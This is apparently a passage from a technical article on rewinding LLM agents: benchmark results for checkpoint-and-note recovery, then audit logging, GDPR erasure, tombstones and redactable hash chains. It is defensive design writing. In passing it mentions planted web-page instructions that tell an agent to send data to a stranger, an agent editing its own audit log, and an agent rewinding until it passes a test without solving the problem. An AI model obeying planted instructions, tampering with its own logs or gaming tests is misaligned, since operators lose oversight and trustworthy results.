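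On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing collection of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 78.7% when it continued, 70.8% when it started over and 83.1% when it rewound. Rewinding solved about four more tasks than continuing, and the paper gives no error bars. Starting over did worse than continuing here, so it isn't a dependable substitute for rewinding.

One MettleBench task shows why the three can differ. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files.

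- The continuing agent made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements.
- The restarting agent got the original files back each time but lost its repairs. After 26 restarts it met 8.
- The rewinding agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repairs, got the files back, had a note about the wrong setting, and met all 10.

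The most direct comparison started from 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had continued until five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. The researchers made two copies of each failed state, with the same context and files, and asked the agent in both to try a different approach, but only one copy could rewind. The copies that could rewind finished the task in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for those that could only continue. The 8% is not a fair estimate of how well continuing works in general, because the comparison used only states where it had already failed. But an operator with a stuck agent is in this situation, and rewinding clearly helped there, although 70% of the runs that could rewind still failed.

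### Half a rewind can be worse than none

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks without rewinding, and the last column shows how much each kind of rewind raised or lowered that figure.

| Version | Solved | Compared with never rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% | +25.6 points |
| Files not restored | 43.9% | −18.3 points |
| Context not restored | 65.9% | +3.7 points |
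| No note | 51.2% | −11.0 points |

Restoring the context without the files did the most harm. In the migration, the agent's context would end just after it created the tables, but the workspace would still contain the wrong script and the wrong charges. The agent would have no record of making them and no reason to check them.

Rewinding without a note was also worse than never rewinding, because the agent loses the record of what it has already tried. The test probably exaggerates this effect, because the agents ran at temperature zero. Without a note, the first request after the rewind is identical to the original, so the model will usually give the same reply. At a normal temperature, the second attempt would differ more often by chance.

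When the rewind restored only the files, the agent's context still included the reason it had failed, but it also described files that no longer existed. The gain of 3.7 points is about three tasks, too few to show that this kind of rewind helps.

### Conditions that favoured the rewind

A checking program alerted the agent to its failures and gave rough reasons for them. The migration had no such check. The results therefore apply to what happens after someone detects an error, and don't show that agents would detect a silent one.

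The team that built AgentRewind also built its main benchmark, and a language model wrote the tasks' requirements. Many tasks involve operations that are hard to undo, such as overwriting a source file or deleting Git history, after which rewinding is most useful. However, every task can be solved without rewinding, and a program scored the results without using a language model. Rewinding's lead over continuing was much smaller on Terminal-Bench, at 4.4 points, which may be closer to what an operator can expect on tasks that weren't chosen to test rewinding.

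The runs also had no limit on steps or tokens, and the paper doesn't compare the strategies' total token use. The rewinding agents were still improving after the others had levelled off, so some of their lead may come from doing more work. Panigrahy and colleagues' energy study, which included the energy used by failed runs, found a smaller advantage for rewinding.

### Deciding what is still valid

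Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe a system that separates what the agent has learned from what is true at the moment. They call it Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR). Its notes have four parts, which it keeps outside the checkpoints:

| Part | Content | At a rewind | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The goal of the task | Stays the same | "Move all customer records" |
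| Environment | Observed facts, excluded options, and what actions require | Grows | "The database stores $49.99 as 4999" |
| History | Results that earlier attempts reached, and how | Grows | "Attempt 1 loaded the records in small batches" |
| Failure | Why the latest attempt failed, and under what conditions | Replaced | "The script did not divide by 100" |

None of the four parts describes the current state, which the agent learns only from the restored context.

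The same model that acts as the agent also writes the notes, under separate instructions. Only an action and its observed result count as evidence, so the agent's reasoning can't be recorded as fact. Each cause of failure must be listed with the conditions in which it occurred, because an action that failed in one situation may work in another. The notes can't include sweeping claims such as "this file does not exist anywhere". An observation that depended on an action that has since been reversed counts as history, and the agent has to check it again.

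These rules are sensible, but a model has to apply them, and no program checks that it does. They also might not have prevented the migration's error, because the agent did read about dollars in a real document.

In RIR, the model decides when to go back, without needing an outside checker. It reviews the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent requests a rewind, which the model can reject. To choose where to rewind, it first picks a range of steps likely to contain the cause of the obstacle, then the latest checkpoint in that range where the obstacle is absent.

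Yu and colleagues tested the system on household tasks and science experiments in simulated text environments, and on questions that require web searches and files. The table gives the average success rate across the three sets of tasks. The restart method carries a written reflection into a second attempt, and the older rewind method goes back whenever a regular check finds an unreliable step.

| Model | No recovery | Restart with a reflection | Older rewind method | RIR |
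|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

RIR did best on average with every model. The older rewind method did worse than no recovery with two of the three models, so being able to rewind is not enough to improve results. On the science experiments, RIR rewound only about once per task, but it made 10 to 13 extra model calls per task for its reviews and notes.

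The paper also proves that the best policy that can freely choose its return point does at least as well as the best policy that must always restart, because restarting every time is one of its options. The proof doesn't show that a model will choose its return points well.

To separate the effects of notes and rewinding, the researchers ran versions with only one of them on 271 science tasks:

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
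|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 31.4% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Notes without rewinding | 34.0% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Rewinding without notes | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Both | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

For the two stronger models, combining rewinding with notes was clearly better than using either alone. For the weakest, the combination beat rewinding alone by only 1.3 points, or three or four tasks. Rewinding without notes did better than no recovery here, unlike in the AgentRewind experiment. One reason may be that only the acting agent went without the notes, while the reviewing model still had them when it chose the return point.

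### When the note itself is wrong

A wrong note can undo the benefit of a correct rewind. In one of Yu and colleagues' failed runs, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, so every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The reviewing model didn't detect that the hand was full, and it recorded in four entries that the cloth couldn't be picked up.

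The fourth rewind went back far enough, to before the agent took the towel. But the notes still ruled out the cloth, and the agent took the towel again. It used up its 100 steps after nine rewinds.

In another run, the notes were too vague to help. The agent had a recipe for making red paper by mixing paper and red paint. After its first command for the paper failed, the advice in the notes was to find "the correct name or method". The agent read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 variations on the name and the command, but never tried to mix anything.

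The notes are stored outside the checkpoints, so a later rewind doesn't remove a bad one. The operator therefore needs a way to read, correct and withdraw them. Notes are also more useful if they include their evidence. An agent can only obey or ignore "the cloth can't be picked up", but it can work out what to try next from "taking the cloth failed while I was holding a towel".

### Leaving the error in the context

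If the agent needs to know about its mistake, the harness could leave the failed exchange in the context and add a correction, but tests suggest this is less reliable than removing the mistake. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) used scripted conversations in which a user insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then took it back. It tested 14 combinations of seven small open models and two sets of questions. By a strict standard, telling the model to ignore the false claim restored its original behaviour in 2 combinations, asking it to check its own answer in 3, a neutral summary of the conversation in 11, and removing the claim entirely in all 14. ChronoMem's results also favoured removing later memories over telling the model to ignore them.

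Removing a failed call can also make an agent less likely to stop when it should. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied how 13 open models respond to a failed tool call. When the agent couldn't fix the error, such as a denied permission, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the failed call and added a description of it, with advice to stop, to the user's original request, the model stopped only 2% of the time. When they kept the failed call and put the same text in a new message after it, the model stopped 100% of the time. This effect was specific to Llama models. Across the other models, the two methods scored almost the same on average in the synthetic tests.

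Both findings can hold because the two studies removed different kinds of material. Shnaidman removed false claims about questions that the models could often answer from their own knowledge, so the models lost nothing useful. Woo and colleagues removed a true record of what had happened, and the permission was still missing when the agent made its next decision. In the migration, the rewind should remove the false claim that "amounts are in dollars" but keep the true finding that "the guide turned out to be wrong", which the agent still needs.

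The position of the text also mattered. In an earlier test, Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 0 of 60 cases when "Do not call any tool again" was added to the rewritten request, but in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call. This suggests putting a carried-over note in a new message at the end of the restored context, which also preserves the prompt cache. However, neither experiment involved a rewind, and AgentRewind got good results with a system message, so the best position may depend on the model.

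The note should give evidence as well as an instruction. When Shnaidman left the false claim in place but added trusted evidence for the right answer, accuracy rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% when the user only asked the model to ignore the claim. The 92.9% is an upper limit, because the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers. An operator who has found a customer's old invoice has similar evidence, so "amounts are in cents: the invoice for $49.99 appears in the database as 4999" is probably a better note than "ignore the billing guide".

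## Removing bad material while keeping an audit trail

The agent can learn from a carried-over note what went wrong in the last attempt, but an investigator who asks why finance received wrong figures needs the original material, including the false claim that the operator has just removed from the agent's state. Both needs can be met, depending on what "removed" means.

### Four things called deletion

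- Hiding: the harness leaves an event out of the context. The event stays in the log, and a memory entry based on it stays searchable.
- Removing from searchable memory: the harness deletes the entry from the store that the agent searches. The event that created the entry stays in the log.
- Making unreadable: someone destroys the key to encrypted content. The encrypted bytes remain, but nobody can read them.
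- Destroying: someone erases the content itself, in every copy.

In the migration, these have different effects on the claim "amounts are in dollars":

| What the operator has done | The model receives the claim | A memory search finds it | An investigator can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden it | Only if a search brings it back | Yes | Yes |
| Also removed it from memory | No | No | Yes |
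| Made it unreadable or destroyed it | No | No | No |

The first two are enough to correct the agent. The log still contains the outdated billing guide (event 34), the wrong conclusion (35), the memory entry (36) and the plan (37), followed by the loaded records, the manager's approval and the email from step 31. An investigator can trace the email's causes back to the guide.

If the operator had destroyed events 34 and 35, the log would still show that the agent sent a report, but not why the report's amounts were wrong. The investigator might blame the conversion script, which correctly implemented a faulty plan, and leave the guide in place for the next agent.

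### How much an investigator needs

Accountability is a good reason to keep every event and log every deletion, because if people can delete events, whoever caused a mistake can also delete the evidence. But it doesn't require keeping everything an event contains. To establish who was responsible for the report, an investigator needs to know who did what, when and on what grounds, but not the customers' home addresses.

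Diagnosing a fault requires keeping more of the text, because the model responded to exactly what it received. The script at step 20 omitted customers with accented names, and nobody could reproduce that fault from a log in which "customer 1" had replaced the name. An invented name with the same accents would work, but it is hard to know in advance which details matter. That is a reason to keep the full text at least until someone has found the cause.

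Logs can also prove approvals. The company needs the report's text to show what the manager agreed to, but the log can hold just a hash of it. If finance still has the email, anyone can hash the report again and compare the result with the log.

### What deletion achieves

Erasing a leaked password from the log doesn't make it secret again. If the password was in the context, the model provider has received it, and anyone with access to the log may have copied it. The company therefore has to change the password first. The old one is then harmless unless someone also uses it for another account, so erasing it from the log is a sensible precaution.

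A later search may bring false text back, as with the nightly job that reads old conversations. This is a good reason to remove the text from searchable memory, but not to destroy it.

The same applies to planted text, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that tells the agent to send data to a stranger. Investigators need its exact wording to find other documents and memories that contain it. If they use an AI agent to read the log, the instruction reaches a model again, so that agent should have no tools that could carry it out.

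This leaves personal data as the main case for making content unreadable or destroying it, because the law may require it.

### The right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to agents that handle personal data within its territorial reach, whether or not their work is risky. If the migration's company is subject to the GDPR and the customers are individuals, their records count as personal data.

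*Article 17 GDPR Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, the legal text as reproduced by the software company Convert, lists when people can have their data erased "without undue delay". For example, the data may no longer be necessary for its original purpose, or the person may have withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing it.

The right has exceptions. Ireland's regulator lists them in the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They cover processing that is necessary for:

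- freedom of expression
- a legal obligation or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics
- legal claims

The word "necessary" limits what a company can keep. If a customer disputes a charge from the migration, the company can keep the records relevant to the dispute. It probably can't keep every customer's record indefinitely in case someone sues.

### Which agents must keep logs

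The EU AI Act's rules on logs apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification and the screening of job applicants. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I. An agent that moves billing records would probably not count as high-risk, while one that rejects job applicants usually would.

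According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't require an append-only log or the ability to rewind.

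Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers providers, which put a system on the market under their own name, and Article 26(6) (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) covers deployers, which use the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A two-week limit on old records would therefore be too short for a high-risk agent unless the company archived its logs elsewhere.

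These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, sets the starting dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

If a system is already in use on its starting date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

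The six-month minimum doesn't automatically override a request for erasure. Articles 19 and 26(6) make an exception where other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, while the GDPR makes an exception for legal obligations. If an applicant asks for erasure two months after an agent rejected them, the company could probably keep the events that show how the agent reached its decision, which it would also need if the applicant sued. It would have a much weaker case for keeping a phone number that played no part in the decision.

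### Records that nobody can alter

Regulators have addressed unalterable records mainly for blockchains, where many participants hold copies of one growing record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidance in April 2025 and adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, in July 2026.

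In the EDPB's view, technical impossibility doesn't excuse a breach of the GDPR. A blockchain's lifetime is not automatically a suitable retention period, and if its designers didn't provide for deletion, the organisation responsible may have to delete the whole chain. The EDPB recommends using tools other than a blockchain where strong protection against alteration isn't needed.

An agent's log is usually not a blockchain, and these guidelines only partly cover even a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself. But their reasoning probably applies more strongly to an agent's log. Deleting data from a blockchain is difficult because independent participants hold the copies, whereas a company usually controls most copies of its own log.

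### Tombstone events

A tombstone is an event that cancels an earlier one. Suppose the operator wants to remove the memory entry of step 13 but keep the later work:

1. The operator finds the event that created the entry, event 36.
2. The harness appends a tombstone that names event 36, the person who cancelled it and the reason.
3. When the harness next computes the agent's memory, it skips event 36.
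4. The program that maintains the search index deletes the entry.

Unlike a rewind, which hides everything after a checkpoint, a tombstone hides a single event, so anything the agent derived from that event stays visible, such as the rule "this company keeps amounts in dollars". The operator has to find those entries by following the causes recorded in the log and cancel them too. If the reason in the tombstone quotes the false claim, the agent will see the claim again when a program includes the tombstone in the context.

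Rewinding can also undo a tombstone. Suppose an agent saves a planted instruction as event 20, and the operator cancels it with a tombstone at event 50. A rewind to event 32 keeps event 20 but drops its tombstone, so the instruction returns. The harness should therefore collect tombstones from the whole log, as it does for carried-over notes.

A tombstone leaves the original text readable to anyone with access to the log. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy a person's right to have wrong data corrected. The company has to do more if the person is entitled to erasure.

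### Keeping personal data outside the log

The harness can store personal data in a separate table and put only references in the log:

1. Before it appends an event, it replaces the personal data with a random reference, such as "person 8c41".
2. It saves the data in the table under that reference.
3. When it assembles the context, it looks up the reference and inserts the data.
4. To erase the data, someone deletes the row, and the reference no longer leads anywhere.

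The EDPB recommends a similar separation for blockchains. The method's main weakness is free text. If the model writes "Anna Berg was charged twice" in a reply, the harness has to detect the name before logging the reply, and it will sometimes miss it. Even when it catches the name, the remaining details may identify her, for instance if only one customer had two charges of $49.99 that day.

With this method, the result of the fold also depends on a table that can change. Rewinding to event 32 after the erasure would produce a context with a gap or a placeholder where the name was. This is what erasure should do, but the restored state would no longer be identical to the original. Strict replay in ActiveGraph would stop at the first model request that had contained the name.

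### Destroying a person's key

With encryption, the data can stay in the log until someone has to erase it:

1. The harness creates a separate key for each person and saves it outside the log.
2. It encrypts that person's data before appending it.
3. It decrypts the data whenever it assembles a context that needs it.
4. To erase the data, someone destroys every copy of the key.

Destroying the key erases data even in copies that are hard to edit, such as old backups on tape. But it fails if the key survives in a backup or someone copied it earlier. If the harness encrypted a message about Anna Berg and another person with Berg's key, destroying that key would also erase the information about the other person. The harness would have to encrypt each person's part separately.

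The EDPB still treats encrypted personal data as personal data. It warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually become obsolete if the record lasts indefinitely. A company that controls its own log can reduce this risk by also destroying the encrypted text once the backups containing it have expired.

### A hash chain that survives redaction

A hash chain makes unauthorised changes to a log detectable. Each event has a link, which is a hash computed from the event and the previous link, so changing one event changes every later link. In a simple chain, lawful redaction would look like tampering. The harness can avoid this by first computing a fingerprint of the payload, and then computing the link from the fingerprint:

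pᵢ = H(saltᵢ, payloadᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, pᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, pᵢ the fingerprint and hᵢ the link. The salt is a long random number stored with the payload. A real chain would also include each event's position, time and actor in the link.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit fingerprints. Each link is the last two digits of 7 times the previous link plus the fingerprint, starting from 0.

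| Event | Payload | Fingerprint | Calculation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Amounts are in dollars" | 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| 2 | Anna Berg's customer record | 17 | 7 × 42 + 17 = 311 | 11 |
| 3 | Manager approves the report | 63 | 7 × 11 + 63 = 140 | 40 |
| 4 | Agent sends the report | 08 | 7 × 40 + 8 = 288 | 88 |

To redact event 2, the company deletes the customer record and its salt but keeps the fingerprint, 17. An auditor can still check the other three payloads against their fingerprints and recompute all four links, and the chain again ends in 88.

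If the harness had instead replaced the record with "[removed]" and computed a new fingerprint, say 55, the later links would have been 49, 06 and 50, and the final 50 would have failed the check. The chain would also have failed if someone had changed the manager's approval to a refusal. If the refusal's fingerprint were 71, the last two links would have been 48 and 44.

A successful check shows that event 2 was in the log between events 1 and 3 and that nobody altered the others, but not what event 2 contained or whether anyone had a good reason to remove it. Someone could redact a manager's refusal in the same way, so the harness should append an event that records who removed the payload, when and why.

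The auditor also needs a copy of the final link, 88, stored where the log's administrators can't change it. Otherwise an administrator could alter an event, recompute every link after it and present a chain that passes the auditor's check.

Without the salt, if event 2 contained only a five-digit customer number, anyone could hash all 100,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. The EDPB considers hashes without a salt or key generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. Once the company deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the fingerprint to the person, provided that the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. But the company will then be unable to prove which report the manager approved, because that proof requires the salt.

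The guidelines are not entirely clear about hashes. One passage recommends keyed hashes to prove that data exists elsewhere, but a later one advises against recording personal data in hashed form at all. The guidelines do accept in principle that a transaction emptied of its meaning can remain on a chain so that people can verify the other transactions.

### Following the copies

By the time Anna Berg asks for her data to be erased, the harness may have copied her record many times. The table applies when the log, snapshots, forks and backups store her data encrypted with her own key.

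| Copy | After redacting the original log | After destroying her key | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | Survives | Unreadable | Delete it or rebuild it from the redacted log |
| Fork with its own copy of the events | Survives | Unreadable | Redact the fork as well |
| Summary in plain text | Survives | Survives | Delete it or write a new one |
| Embedding | Survives | Survives | Delete it from the search index |
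| Backup | Survives | Unreadable, if it doesn't contain the key | Let it expire |
| Email to finance | Survives | Survives | Ask finance to delete her details |

Some forks share stored events instead of copying them, so redacting a shared event once affects every branch that uses it. Snapshots that list content by hash have a similar advantage, because deleting one piece removes it from every snapshot that refers to it. The harness then needs a rule for handling the missing piece, or restoring a snapshot may fail.

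Summaries are the hardest to find, because a model may have described a person without using their name. A search for "Anna Berg" would miss "the customer who complained about two charges". If the harness recorded which events went into each summary, the log can help find these cases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that programs can find similar texts. It can reveal something about the words even though it doesn't contain them, and it can lead a search back to a stored copy.

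File checkpoints in Git need separate treatment because deleting a file in a new commit leaves it in the old ones. Removing it from the old commits means rewriting them, which changes their identifiers, so the event log may then refer to checkpoints that no longer exist.

Restoring the database from last month's backup also brings back the records the company has erased since then. The company should keep a list of erasures outside the backups and apply it after each restore, before any agent starts. The list should contain references instead of names, or it will become another copy of the personal data.

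### Who may rewind, and where to log it

A rewind can remove a correction as easily as an error. It can restore a planted memory, an old permission or a faulty script that someone has already repaired. Permission to rewind should therefore depend on what the rewind affects:

| Action | Who should be able to do it |
|---|---|
| Rewind the agent's own context and workspace, with no external effects since the checkpoint | The agent or an operator |
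| Rewind past an external effect, or rewind state that other agents share | An operator |
| Destroy a payload or a key | A data protection officer, with a second person's approval |
| Read hidden or cancelled events | Investigators |

AgentRewind shows why it can be useful to let an agent rewind its own work. But the agent shouldn't be able to change the log, the list of used approvals or the record of external effects. Destroying data needs stricter control than rewinding, because an operator can undo a rewind if the later history still exists. ChronoMem discards the later history, so investigators lose it too.

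The record of the migration's rewind might read "Operator 14, 4 October, 09:20, from event 120 to event 32, wrong unit since event 35". It should also list what the harness restored. As with external effects, the harness should log the planned rewind before starting it and the result afterward.

The audit log has to be stored where neither the agent nor a rewind can change it. If the log is a file in the agent's workspace, restoring the workspace to step 11 also restores the log to step 11, which accidentally erases the record of the rewind. An agent that can run shell commands could also edit the file. A separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones avoids both problems, as long as the agent doesn't have the service's administrator password.

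The record also matters when the final result looks good. Suppose an agent fails a test 26 times, rewinds after each failure and passes on the 27th attempt. The current branch shows only the attempt that passed. A reviewer who can see the 26 rewinds has good reason to check whether the agent solved the problem or happened to find an answer that passes.
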